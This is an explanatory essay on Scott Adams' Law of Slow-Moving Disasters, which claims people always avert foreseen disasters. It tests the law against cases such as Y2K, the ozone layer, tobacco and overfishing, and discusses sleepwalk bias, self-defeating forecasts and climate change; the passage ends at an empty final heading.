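# Adams' Law of Slow-Moving Disasters and Complacency about AI Risk

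## What does the law say, and where did it come from?

Adams' Law of Slow-Moving Disasters is the claim that people avert any disaster they can see coming well in advance. The American cartoonist Scott Adams coined the law and used it to explain why climate change ranked near the bottom of his worries. He thought it also applied to the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence. His critics answered that people have foreseen many disasters and suffered them anyway, and that faith in the law could make people careless about the next one.

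Adams, a native of Windham, New York, died on 13 January 2026 at the age of 68, according to the encyclopedia article *Scott Adams*. He was famous for *Dilbert*, a comic strip about office life that ran from 1989 to 2025, according to the comics encyclopedia Lambiek. The strip drew on his years at the telephone company Pacific Bell. Scott Alexander's essay *The Dilbert Afterlife* describes the decades Adams then spent trying to succeed at something other than comics, with business books, a restaurant, a vitamin-fortified burrito and a philosophical novella. He also kept a blog and later a video show, and in 2016 he announced his support for Donald Trump. Many newspapers dropped *Dilbert* in 2023 after Adams made racist remarks on the show.

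The law comes from Adams's blogging. Adams had an MBA and called himself a trained hypnotist, and he told his readers that he had no way to evaluate the work of climate scientists. His law is roughly the same kind of thing as Murphy's law, a maxim named after a person. He had already coined another maxim, the Dilbert principle, that companies promote their least competent people into management to keep them away from the actual work. That was a joke with a point, but he seems to have meant the law of slow-moving disasters more seriously, since he drew real conclusions from it.

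### The wordings and their dates

The fullest early version comes from a post on Adams's Dilbert blog. The original page has not been found, but in 2016 a reader of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI, copied a long passage from it into a comment. The comment appears under Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), an essay on a related idea. The passage is undated, but Adams mentions in it that the US deficit was shrinking, the stock market surging and the price of gold plummeting, which fits 2013 well and few other years.

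He was certainly using the name soon afterwards. The LessWrong post *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big"* summarises a fifteen-minute telephone conversation in which Adams cited the law, by name, as his reason for optimism about the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence. Another LessWrong post, dated 12 January 2014, links to the review, so the conversation probably took place by then.

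Adams expressed a similar thought, without naming the law, in a list of remarks on global warming that *The Future?*, a page by the conservative advocacy group FreedomWorks, took from his blog. "Every other predicted type of global doom hasn't happened because of human resourcefulness," he wrote, adding that no climate model can predict such resourcefulness. This may be an early version of the law or a later restatement, since the FreedomWorks page is also undated. There Adams credited human ingenuity with defeating every predicted doom and set no condition about how early anyone saw it coming. The named law has that condition, and most of the later argument depends on it.

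Adams returned to the law in a blog post, "The Non-Expert Problem and Climate Change Science". The climate scientist Judith Curry (2016), in *Climate Heretic*, dated the post to the week before 5 December 2016. The relevant passage survives at length in a sports forum thread, *Scott Adams on Climate Change* (2016). In it, Adams referred to the "Adams Law of Slow-Moving Disasters" and stated the law in its boldest form. His wordings of the law differ more than they first appear to.

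| Occasion | What happens | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dilbert blog post, about 2013 | "we find a way to avoid it" | "whenever humanity can see a slow-moving disaster coming" |
| Telephone interview, by January 2014 | it "gets fixed" | "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice" |
| Blog post on climate science, December 2016 | "an unbroken track record of avoiding doom" | "When we see a disaster coming" |

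In the blog post of about 2013, humanity avoids the disasters, but the interview doesn't specify who fixes them. The "track record" of 2016 is strictly a claim about the past, so it could be true even if the next disaster still arrived. Adams made a prediction a few paragraphs later, when he wrote that if the danger from climate change is real, "we'll find ways to scrub the atmosphere as needed."

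Two blogs then quoted the conclusion of the 2016 post without any examples that readers could check it against. Curry's excerpts included a sentence in which Adams wrote that people always find a way to fix dangers they see far in the future, but left out the name of the law. A post on another blog, *Worth Reading* (2016), quoted the closing lines, including "We always find ways to avoid slow-moving dangers."

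Adams is not known to have stated the law by name again. In a June 2017 interview that touched on the same subject, he made a different argument. He said in The Federalist's *Scott Adams Explains His Pivot To Climate Change* (2017) that the world faces so many possible catastrophes that it makes no sense to single out one and spend trillions on it, and he asked about protection against a nuclear attack, a meteor or a pandemic. This argument about scarce money fits a little awkwardly with the law, because someone who believed that people fix every danger they foresee would have less reason to ask who would pay for protection.

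### The examples Adams gave

Adams supported the law with examples and offered little theory. His blog post from about 2013 gives four. Thomas Malthus, the English economist, predicted that a growing population would run out of food, but in Adams's telling, people improved their farming technology. When Adams was a child, people generally assumed that a global nuclear war would destroy the world; he granted that there had been a few close calls, but there had been no all-out war so far. Forecasters had expected the oil to be gone by then, but drillers kept finding new ways to extract it, and the United States unexpectedly became a net provider of energy. Finally, the American debt was expected to ruin the economy but had not.

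By 2016, Adams' list still included food and oil, but no longer nuclear war or the debt. He had added the Year 2000 bug, which people feared would make computers that stored years as two digits fail when 1999 gave way to 2000. He ended the list with "and so on".

### What the four terms leave open

Adams did not define what counts as a disaster, how slow it must be, or what it means to see one coming or avoid it, so a reader who wants to test the law has to settle these questions first. The discussion of his wording under the *How to Fail* review shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. The first person to comment on it remarked that there was "quite a bit of wiggle room in that".

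The law's meaning depends on what counts as a disaster, and Adams' wording varies. In 2016 he wrote of avoiding "doom", and in his remarks on global warming of "global doom", but elsewhere he promised escape from disasters in general. If doom means the end of humanity, nobody would survive to report an exception, so the claim could never be proved wrong. People can look for exceptions if a disaster is anything that kills or ruins people in great numbers, and the same commenter immediately offered seven, including Hitler, overfishing, tobacco and the African slave trade.

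One reader commenting on Schubert's essay thought Adams's list looked like a collection of media scares and asked how many of them had been real disasters in the making. When a forecast is a false alarm, nobody has to do anything to prevent the disaster. Such a case supports the law only if "disaster" includes disasters that were predicted but were never going to happen.

The word "seen" leaves open who must see the disaster coming and when to start counting. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, several American agencies held pieces of the relevant information but nobody put them together, so it is unclear whether the United States saw the attacks coming. The LessWrong commenters disagreed more sharply about the slave trade. One counted from the Quaker campaign of the 1780s and found the response impressively quick, since campaigners founded an abolition society in 1787 and the British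 trade ended twenty years later. Another argued that slavers knew what they were doing to people from the first voyage, and so counted from the early sixteenth century, which makes the response nearly three hundred years long.

The word "slow" fits Adams's examples poorly. A nuclear war could be over in an afternoon, and the Year 2000 bug had an exact deadline. But people knew about both dangers for years beforehand, as they did about the exhaustion of oil. So the interview's phrase "plenty of advance notice" is probably closer to what Adams had in mind than the law's name is. The quantity that matters is the warning time, meaning the time between the first credible sign of a danger and the point after which nobody can avert it. It can be long for a sudden event, and almost zero for a gradual one that people notice only when the damage is beyond repair.

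But Adams never defined how much notice is plenty. If it means "enough to fix the problem", the law becomes the claim that people fix every disaster they have enough time to fix, and a defender could explain away any failure by saying the notice must have been too short. To forecast anything, the law needs a measure of sufficient warning that people can apply before they know the outcome.

"Avoided" is the vaguest of the four. It can mean that the harm never came, that it came and people then brought it under control, or that it turned out smaller than it might have been. One commenter asked whether Hitler counts as fixed, given that he was defeated before he could kill the far larger number of people he wanted to. It is also unclear whether luck counts. In the blog post, Adams wrote that "we find a way", which suggests that people acted to prevent the harm. A reader commenting on Schubert's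 essay objected for this reason to counting the Cold War, which came close to a nuclear launch several times and ended when the Soviet Union fell apart, to nearly everyone's surprise. The 2016 wording is easier to satisfy, since a track record of avoiding doom can include doom avoided by accident.

Smoking shows how these choices can change the verdict on a single case. The two commenters under the *How to Fail* review agreed on most of the facts. Researchers had established at least six decades earlier that tobacco kills, regulation and public education had since reduced deaths in the United States, and deaths worldwide were still rising. One commenter considered this a success because the United States had dealt with its disaster within a few decades. On this view, the rising toll in developing countries, where mass cigarette smoking was newer, was a separate crisis that those countries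 would probably handle in the same way. The other commenter considered smoking a clear counterexample. He counted deaths everywhere as one problem and argued that, whatever "fixed" means, a problem that is still getting worse has not been fixed. He thought deaths should have peaked worldwide by 2000, because they had begun to fall in rich countries by then and he saw no compelling reason why the rest of the world could not have managed the same.

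Both readings are consistent, but the second is closer to what Adams wrote. His claim was about humanity, and a remedy that reaches only some countries leaves much of humanity facing the disaster.

### How strong a claim is it?

Even with its terms settled, readers can take the law as a universal rule or as a tendency. Adams's words "whenever", "any", "always" and "unbroken" suggest a universal rule, which a single clear exception would refute. A sympathetic reader may instead take him to mean that people usually avert the disasters they foresee. That weaker claim can be true despite quite a few exceptions, but it is much less reassuring about any particular danger, since that danger might be one of the exceptions.

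Schubert's claim was more modest still, though it is easy to confuse with Adams's law because both point away from pessimism. He argued that forecasters suffer from what he called sleepwalk bias, a tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they foresee. When the LessWrong reader posted Adams's law beneath the essay as a related idea, Schubert replied that Adams had made a claim about what happens all things considered, while he was offering one reason for less pessimism, which stronger reasons on the other side might outweigh. He added that he was not claiming people never sleepwalk into a disaster.

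Either idea can hold without the other, because sleepwalk bias concerns the gap between forecasts and outcomes, while the law concerns outcomes alone. Suppose people avert six out of every ten disasters they foresee, but forecasters expect them to avert only three. The law then fails in four cases out of ten, but the forecasters' bias is large. If people instead avert nine in ten and forecasters expect exactly that, the tendency to avert foreseen disasters is strong and there is no bias.

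Each version therefore needs different evidence. A single counterexample refutes the exceptionless law. Establishing sleepwalk bias requires comparing old forecasts with what followed. Testing the tendency requires counting foreseen disasters, including the ones that happened. A commenter under Schubert's essay described doing this by gathering a representative sample of predictions and warnings and checking how they turned out, which he thought would be "pretty hard to do". Adams's five examples are not a representative sample, because he picked them to illustrate a rule he already believed.

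## Does the historical record support it?

A past case supports the law only if the danger was real, people saw it coming, and their efforts prevented the disaster. Of Adams's five examples, only the Year 2000 bug comes close to meeting all three conditions. Food, nuclear war, oil and the American debt each fail at least one condition or meet it only in part. The rescue of the ozone layer is the best case for the law, though Adams isn't known to have used it.

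### Adams's five examples

Malthus argued in 1798 that population, if unchecked, grows exponentially while food production grows only linearly, so population must eventually reach the limit of what the land can feed. A commenter under *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* objected that Adams had presented this conditional claim as an unconditional one. Malthus thought hunger would come if people multiplied without limit, and he named other things that could hold numbers down, including late marriage and celibacy. His claim was closer to a warning about what will happen unless people act than to a prediction of what will happen all things considered.

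The historian Bret Devereaux (2025), in *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus*, accepts Malthus's logic but rejects his premises. Malthus wrote at the start of the demographic transition, when death rates had fallen but birth rates hadn't yet, so population was growing unusually fast. He took that growth to be normal. Birth rates later fell too, as they have in nearly every society that has become richer and better educated. Devereaux expects world population to peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and says farmers can already grow enough food for that many people.

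Adams was about half right. Better farming mattered, and some of it was a deliberate response to the threat of hunger, such as the high-yielding wheat that the agronomist Norman Borlaug bred from the 1940s onwards. But much of the danger went away because couples had fewer children than their grandparents did, and they weren't doing so to prevent famine.

The danger of nuclear war was real and widely recognized, and governments acted on it. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, and later agreements helped to reduce the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today. Luck and individual judgement also mattered. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the alarm was false. The later collapse of the Soviet Union also reduced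 the danger, though nobody had planned it as a way to avoid war.

The larger difficulty is that the weapons still exist, so nobody can yet count nuclear war as avoided. Decades of peace between nuclear powers are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because they are consistent with an alarming level of risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be 0.99 to the power of 77, or about 46%.

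The danger of running out of oil may never have been what people thought. Popular forecasts of exhaustion divided the known reserves by yearly consumption. But "known reserves" means the oil that companies have found and can extract at a profit, and this quantity grows when prices rise or drilling improves. BP's annual statistics put the world's proved reserves at about 680 billion barrels in 1980 and 1.7 trillion in 2020, after forty more years of pumping. Adams was early in calling the United States a net provider of energy, but he was right that it was heading that way. The country still imported more energy than it exported in 2013 and became a net exporter in 2019.

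Drillers worked hard for this result, but they were responding to prices and would have looked for oil whether or not anyone had predicted disaster. Devereaux thinks the world may never run out of oil, because renewable energy will make the last of it not worth extracting. The example shows that markets can relieve a shortage, but it is poor evidence that humanity averts real disasters.

The debt is the weakest of the five. Adams wrote that the deficit was shrinking, but another commenter under Schubert's essay pointed out that he had substituted the deficit, which is what the government borrows in a year, for the debt, which is everything it owes. The deficit had fallen from $1.4 trillion in the 2009 fiscal year to about $680 billion in 2013, but the debt rose throughout. It was $16.7 trillion in September 2013 and passed $38 trillion in October 2025, when the yearly deficit was back up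 to about $1.8 trillion. Adams also pointed to the falling price of gold, which investors buy when they are worried about the currency. Gold ended 2013 at around $1,200 an ounce and passed $4,000 in October 2025.

The debt may not ruin the economy. Economists disagree about how much the United States can safely borrow, and the predicted ruin hasn't come. But nobody has averted it either, and the debt has more than doubled since Adams declared the worry over.

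The record is much better for the remaining example, the Year 2000 bug. Programmers had to find and change every place where old software handled a two-digit year. One who worked on accounting systems said a typical repair was to add 100 to any year below 50, so that the program would treat 01 as coming after 99. He had to start well before the deadline because contracts with payments due after 1999 were already failing. Another programmer led a team that spent more than two years on software for real-time finance, much of it devising tests, because some of the faults showed up only in testing.

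Y2K faults that were missed could do harm. In early 2000, a computer at a hospital in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women, giving them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The size of the disaster that the repairs prevented is harder to estimate. Italy and Russia spent far less than the United States or Britain and had little trouble, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But Italy and Russia also relied less on old software and could use repairs that others had paid for. Still, the danger was real, and people foresaw it and deliberately fixed it.

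### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere, break apart in ultraviolet light and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, a general agreement to protect the ozone layer, and British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production, and later amendments turned the limits into a phase-out.

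The binding treaty came thirteen years after the hypothesis, and it worked. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated continued growth in CFC production and found that it would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. Instead, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere is falling. The treaty's scientific advisers estimated in the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, around 2045 over the Arctic and around 2066 over the Antarctic. Their next full report, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year and may revise those dates.

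The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress because it also depends on the weather. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026). The 2026 hole was large because an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica kept the air inside cold, which helps chlorine destroy ozone. Newman estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-destroying gas as it did in 2000.

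The ozone layer's repair isn't finished and still needs attention. After monitoring stations detected unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, researchers traced at least half of them to a single region, and emissions then fell substantially. The treaty also lets manufacturers use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material (feedstock) for making other chemicals, on the assumption that very little escapes, but the leakage has been larger than expected. Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimated it at 3.6% of production, compared with 0.5% in their reference case, and calculated that it could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. MIT reported that the recovery date in their model moves from 2066 to 2073.

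Ozone is therefore a success for the law, although people only stopped the damage from becoming catastrophic and didn't prevent it altogether. The hole opened before the treaty existed, and some of the gases last more than a century. Antarctic ozone will recover about ninety years after the first warning.

### The counterexamples, and what "fixed" means

LessWrong commenters who argued over Adams's law named tobacco, overfishing, antibiotic resistance and the Atlantic slave trade among its failures. A more sympathetic commenter replied that nobody can judge whether people fixed a disaster "in time" without settling what the disaster was, who should have responded, and by when. He used the Mongol conquests as an example. Listing "the Mongols" as a single failure combines two very different responses. The Mamluks of Egypt organised an excellent defence after Baghdad fell, whereas China's Song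 dynasty had watched the Mongol army grow for decades.

His opponent thought most of this was irrelevant. He argued that the question of responsibility doesn't matter because Adams's law doesn't specify who will fix a disaster. His own test was that a problem still getting worse has not been fixed, and applying it requires only enough of a definition to show whether the disaster was growing. He also argued that any delay is too long when people inflict the harm knowingly, just as a man who sets fire to his own house has not averted a disaster by calling the fire brigade in time to save most of it.

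This test is good because people can apply it without first agreeing on a deadline. But it is lenient toward the law, since a problem can stop growing and still kill millions of people a year. The answer also depends on what one measures, as tobacco shows.

In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. One of the commenters said during the argument that the number of smokers worldwide was still rising, but that is no longer true. The World Health Organization reported in 2025 that the number of tobacco users fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, while the world's population grew by about two billion. Changes in deaths lag behind changes in smoking, because smoking usually kills people decades after they start. In a 2021 study in *The Lancet* covering 204 countries, Marissa Reitsma and colleagues attributed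 7.7 million deaths in 2019 to smoking and expected the yearly toll to rise further unless governments did more.

Defenders of the law can fairly say that humanity is now bringing tobacco under control. But the WHO estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century, and most of them died after the evidence of 1950 appeared. If a disaster counts as averted even after such a delay, the law gives the people living through it very little reassurance.

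Overfishing is a clearer counterexample. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counts a stock as overfished when it is too depleted to yield its largest sustainable catch. About 10% of the marine stocks it assessed were overfished in 1974, compared with 35.5% of the 2,570 stocks in its 2025 review. The share has kept rising half a century after the FAO began tracking it, even though most of the major tuna stocks are in good shape and sustainable stocks supply 77% of the catch from the stocks the FAO assessed.

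Antibiotic resistance had perhaps the clearest early warning of all. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little of it could breed microbes the drug wouldn't kill. Researchers estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that resistance directly caused 1.06 million deaths in 1990 and 1.14 million in 2021. The 2021 figure was slightly lower than the 2019 one, probably because precautions against COVID-19 had also reduced other infections. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five but rose by more than 80% among people over seventy. The researchers forecast 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050.

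Some of that increase reflects a larger and older population, so the death toll alone doesn't show that the problem is getting worse. But in 2025 the WHO reported that resistance had also increased between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40% of the combinations of drug and bacterium it monitors. The commenter who proposed this example called the outcome uncertain, and it still is. Because the problem is getting worse, though, it counts as unfixed under the test.

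Whether the slave trade supports the law depends on the starting date. The sympathetic commenter starts in the 1780s, which is too late even for organised objections. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery in 1688, nearly 120 years before Britain banned the trade in 1807. The rest of the trade did not collapse soon after the ban, as he suggested it had. About a quarter of the roughly 12.5 million Africans whom slavers forced onto ships bound for the Americas left after 1807, and the traffic continued into the 1860s.

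He also argued that it was odd to fault earlier Christians for ignoring something that only an abolitionist would have called a disaster. His opponent answered that the law concerns disasters, and that if the trade was a disaster by our best judgement, it was one whatever its contemporaries thought. The opponent's argument is stronger about the harm, since the enslaved people certainly knew what was happening to them. The example refutes the idea that humanity acts as a single "we", because the people who could have stopped the trade earliest were making money from it while others suffered the disaster.

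### Why a list of examples proves little

Overfishing and antibiotic resistance refute the law as a rule without exceptions, provided that "disaster" includes harms short of human extinction. A defender could claim instead that people usually succeed in averting slow-moving disasters, but five examples can't establish that either, even if all were sound.

Suppose each foreseen disaster strikes anyway with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of five successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)⁵, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.45. Five successes out of five are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with people failing to avert nearly half of the disasters they foresee. Showing at the same confidence level that the failure rate is below 5% would take 59 successes in a row.

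Even this calculation is too generous to Adams, because it assumes that he drew his cases at random. Someone who looks only for successes will find five whatever the failure rate. His critics' cases are biased in the same way, because they were looking for failures. One commenter under Schubert's essay quickly produced four more, including the First World War, the 2008 financial crisis and the sinking of the *Titanic*, whose crew had more than two and a half hours to load the lifeboats and still launched many partly empty.

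Memory distorts the lists further. A prevented disaster leaves little damage to remember, and many people now remember the Year 2000 bug as a false alarm because the repairs worked. No damage follows a mistaken warning either, so people who look back only casually cannot tell it from a warning that led to prevention.

Nobody has yet drawn the representative sample of past warnings that would correct for all this. *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy* (Olson and Rejeski, 2018) cites one of the more systematic attempts, a European Environment Agency review of 88 cases. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who did the review, collected environmental and health alarms that somebody had dismissed as false, and concluded that only four clearly were. That is useful evidence against treating old warnings as media scares. But because the review includes only disputed warnings, it can't be used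 to estimate how often people avert the dangers they foresee.

No method of sampling would help with the worst disasters, since nobody survives an extinction to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom calculated the size of this effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose a catastrophe had probability *P* of striking during some period of the past, and observers had probability *Q* of still existing afterwards if it struck. Observers who look back will find the catastrophe in their history with probability *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*), which is less than *P*. If *P* is one half and *Q* is one tenth, this is about 9%, so people who judged the danger by their own history alone would underestimate it more than fivefold. As *Q* approaches zero, so does the probability of finding the catastrophe in the record, however likely it was to strike.

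Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall gave a partial reply in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), arguing that long survival is still evidence of safety. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and if the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes had been above 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million. They modelled several ways in which survivorship could bias this estimate and found that the bias was unlikely to change the result much.

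This reply does little to support Adams's law. The three researchers said they could give no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war. For almost all of those 200,000 years, nobody could have foreseen an asteroid, let alone deflected one. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that natural catastrophes of that size are rare, but people did nothing to avert them.

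## Why are some foreseen disasters averted and others not?

People often fail to avert a foreseen disaster because they cannot agree on a remedy or cannot build one in time. Adams's law includes neither difficulty. Schubert thought forecasters underestimate how hard people will try, but he also listed five conditions that make failure more likely. Climate change meets at least two of them.

### Why forecasters may be too gloomy

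*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* gives two causes for the bias. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. Forecasting the response to rising emissions, for example, means guessing what voters, engineers and governments will do once they are worried. Schubert's examples include Karl Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a bloody revolution. Some of them did more than he expected. Bismarck's government gave German workers sickness insurance in 1883, partly to draw them away from the socialists. Marx's forecast was closer to right about Russia, where the rulers did too little to prevent the revolution of 1917.

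The other cause is confusion between predictions, which take people's response into account, and warnings, which assume that nobody acts. "If nobody repairs the software, payments will fail in January 2000" remained a sound warning after programmers made the repairs, but anyone who read it as a prediction would have called it wrong. Schubert thought that forecasters and their audiences often confuse the two, which makes old forecasts look more pessimistic than their authors were.

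Some forecasters may deliberately blur the difference between predicting a disaster and warning of what will happen if people do nothing. Everyone knows that people will act on a serious danger, so the warning is easy to dismiss, and a flat prediction is more alarming. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this is why climate scientists sound gloomier in the popular media than in their papers, though it offers no data on how much gloomier.

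Even a large sleepwalk bias would justify only a modest change to a forecast. A forecaster who put the chance of a disaster at 40% might lower it to 30% after learning about the bias, but not to zero. Schubert added that people who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) may already have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

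A self-defeating prediction is a forecast that becomes less likely to come true because people react to it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if nobody acts, and maximum effort would cut that risk by 90%. Suppose also that people's effort, as a share of the maximum, is twice the forecast risk, up to 100%. If the forecast is *f*, the remaining risk is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 2*f*), or 0.5 − 0.9*f*, for any forecast up to 50%.

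| Forecast | Effort | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 45.5% |
| 26.3% | 52.6% | 26.3% |
| 50% | 100% | 5% |

If a forecaster puts the risk at 50%, people are frightened into full effort and the risk falls to 5%, so the forecaster will probably look foolish afterwards. If the forecast is zero, the risk stays at 50%. The only accurate forecast is about 26%, the solution to *f* = 0.5 − 0.9*f*, where *f* is the forecast and the right side is the resulting risk. But the accurate forecast leaves people in about five times as much danger as the forecast of 50%, so a forecaster who cares about the outcome has a reason to exaggerate.

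A reader commenting on the self-defeating predictions essay pointed out that an accurate forecast of this kind must exist if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. It may not exist if the response comes in jumps. For example, if people did nothing until the forecast reached 20% and then made full effort, the risk would be 50% after any forecast below 20% and 5% after any forecast of 20% or more, so no forecast would be accurate.

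The essay recommends conditional forecasts, which avoid the problem. In the model, a forecaster could announce a 50% risk if nobody acts and a 5% risk with full effort. Both statements are correct whatever people do next, and a government can compare them to see how much its effort would reduce the risk. But people may dismiss the first statement, as they do other warnings.

### Does believing the law make it false?

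Adams's law is also a forecast that the risk is near zero. Suppose people have made full effort against many dangers like the one in the model, and only one in twenty has ended in disaster. Someone who studies this record might reasonably forecast a 5% risk for the next one. If everybody believes that forecast, effort drops to a tenth of the maximum and the real risk rises to 45.5%, because the record, though correct, came from people who were frightened enough to make full effort.

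The complacency objection to the law is that people who believe it may stop doing what made it look true. Schubert raised the same worry about his own idea, sleepwalk bias. He wrote that optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating, and he thought it would be dangerous to let the idea reduce work on existential risk.

Defenders of the law can reply that it describes how people actually behave, and people respond to alarms. If complacency lets a danger grow, somebody will notice, forecasts will become more pessimistic and effort will return. The model behaves this way if forecasters always announce the previous round's risk. After the complacent round they announce 45.5%, effort rises to 91% and the risk falls to about 9%. The swings then shrink by a tenth each round, and the risk slowly settles at 26%.

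This reply works only for dangers where people survive the rounds in which they are complacent and can reverse the damage done in them. It also depends on most people worrying more than Adams did. If a tenth of the population ignores a forecast of 50% while the rest do all they can, the remaining risk is 9.5% instead of 5%, and if half ignore it, the risk is 27.5%. So the law may describe a population with a few believers fairly well, but it gives nobody a good reason to become one.

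The objection also has a weakness, because the model assumes that more fear always produces more effort, when very frightened people may give up instead. The research group Climate Action Tracker warned against this reaction in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), writing that the coming breach of a major climate target was no excuse for defeatism. People close to despair might try harder if they had some confidence that humanity can fix its problems. But they would need to believe that effort works, whereas the law suggests that the effort will come anyway.

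### When people sleepwalk

In April 2016 Schubert added a list of circumstances in which people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster:

1. It arrives too fast for them to react.
2. It is uncertain or hard to observe, as the 2008 financial crisis was.
3. They can see it, but it isn't salient enough to override more immediate concerns, especially for voters.
4. Conflict gets in the way, or free-riding, in which each party leaves the others to pay for something that benefits them all.
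5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

The first three conditions shorten the warning time or lead people to waste it. The last two lengthen the response time, which is the time people need to agree on, build and enforce a remedy. People can avert a disaster only if they start early enough to complete the response before the disaster arrives. Adams's law covers speed and visibility in the words "slow-moving" and "see coming", but leaves out the other three conditions.

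Those three conditions explain much of the historical record. A company with Year 2000 faults in its software would suffer from them itself and could pay to fix them without anyone else's agreement. A fishing crew that catches less mostly leaves more fish for other crews. Free-riding was a smaller obstacle to protecting the ozone layer, since only a few companies made most of the CFCs. The tobacco industry had strong reason to resist a remedy. This fit is only mild support for the list, because Schubert drew it up knowing the outcomes of many such cases. He also didn't say how to weigh the conditions against each other.

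Schubert's list of conditions suggests where forecasters will go wrong. He guessed that people expect roughly the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere, when it varies a lot from case to case. They would then be too pessimistic about dangers like the Year 2000 bug and too optimistic about dangers that meet several of his conditions.

Climate change has been slow enough to give governments time to act. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet, and governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The warming is also not hard to observe for anyone who trusts temperature measurements. Schubert used climate change as an example of both low salience and free-riding. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, but the benefit is shared with the rest of the world and with people not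 yet born. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty to limit warming, and Climate Action Tracker says that Canada and New Zealand are also rolling back their climate policies.

The slowness of climate change also makes it harder to deal with in one respect. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so the amount of warming depends roughly on total emissions so far. If emissions fell to zero tomorrow, warming would more or less stop, but the planet would not cool down for a very long time. Reversing the warming caused by a late response would mean taking carbon dioxide out of the air.

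### Adams's argument about the climate, and the replies

Adams expected people to do just that. In *The Non-Expert Problem and Climate Change Science* (2016), he added that if the danger wasn't real, he would say he had known all along. He therefore saw little to worry about either way. In the passage preserved in *Scott Adams on Climate Change*, he wrote that a number of removal technologies were "under development", but he did not name them, estimate how much they could remove or at what cost, or say who would pay.

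Most of the post was about whether a non-expert should believe climate scientists. Adams listed six signs that a majority of experts might be wrong and found them all in climate science. The scientists who answered him naturally concentrated on those signs.

Victor Venema, a climate scientist who worked on the quality of temperature records, replied the same day. Adams had claimed that scientists switched from "global warming" to "climate change" when the data failed to show universal warming. Venema pointed out that both terms had been in use from the beginning and that the IPCC had "climate change" in its name. Adams distrusted complicated models, but the basic case for warming doesn't depend on them, since Arrhenius made it without a computer. Adams also thought dissent would end a scientist's career, and Venema answered that his own harsh criticism of climate data had helped his career.

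Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, responded to a later Adams post in a series of tweets in March 2017. Adams had asked how much of the warming was due to people, and suspected that scientists were hiding the number. Honeycutt (2017) reported in *A Perfect (Twitter) Storm* that Schmidt put it at about 110%. The figure can exceed 100% because natural influences alone would have cooled the planet slightly.

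These are good answers about the science, but they don't address the law, because Adams applied it on the assumption that the scientists were right. Venema came closest to addressing it when he wrote that, in the long run, the largest uncertainty about the climate is how much people will do to stop the warming. He thought natural science couldn't predict that, but the law is meant to predict it from a handful of past cases. Venema also argued that uncertainty was a poor reason to wait, since some surprises will be bad.

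The replies to the law itself came mostly from ordinary readers. One commenter under Schubert's essay classed climate change among the disasters that had happened despite the warnings. Another asked whether it really had happened, and was told that it was still happening, with dying coral reefs and a slowing North Atlantic circulation as evidence. The shrinking aquifers under the American Great Plains were also offered as evidence, but they are a weaker example because farmers would be draining them even in a stable climate. A reader of Adams's own blog said of his examples in general that people who grow up after a loss tend to conclude it wasn't so bad, because they never knew what things were like before.

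### What has happened to the climate since

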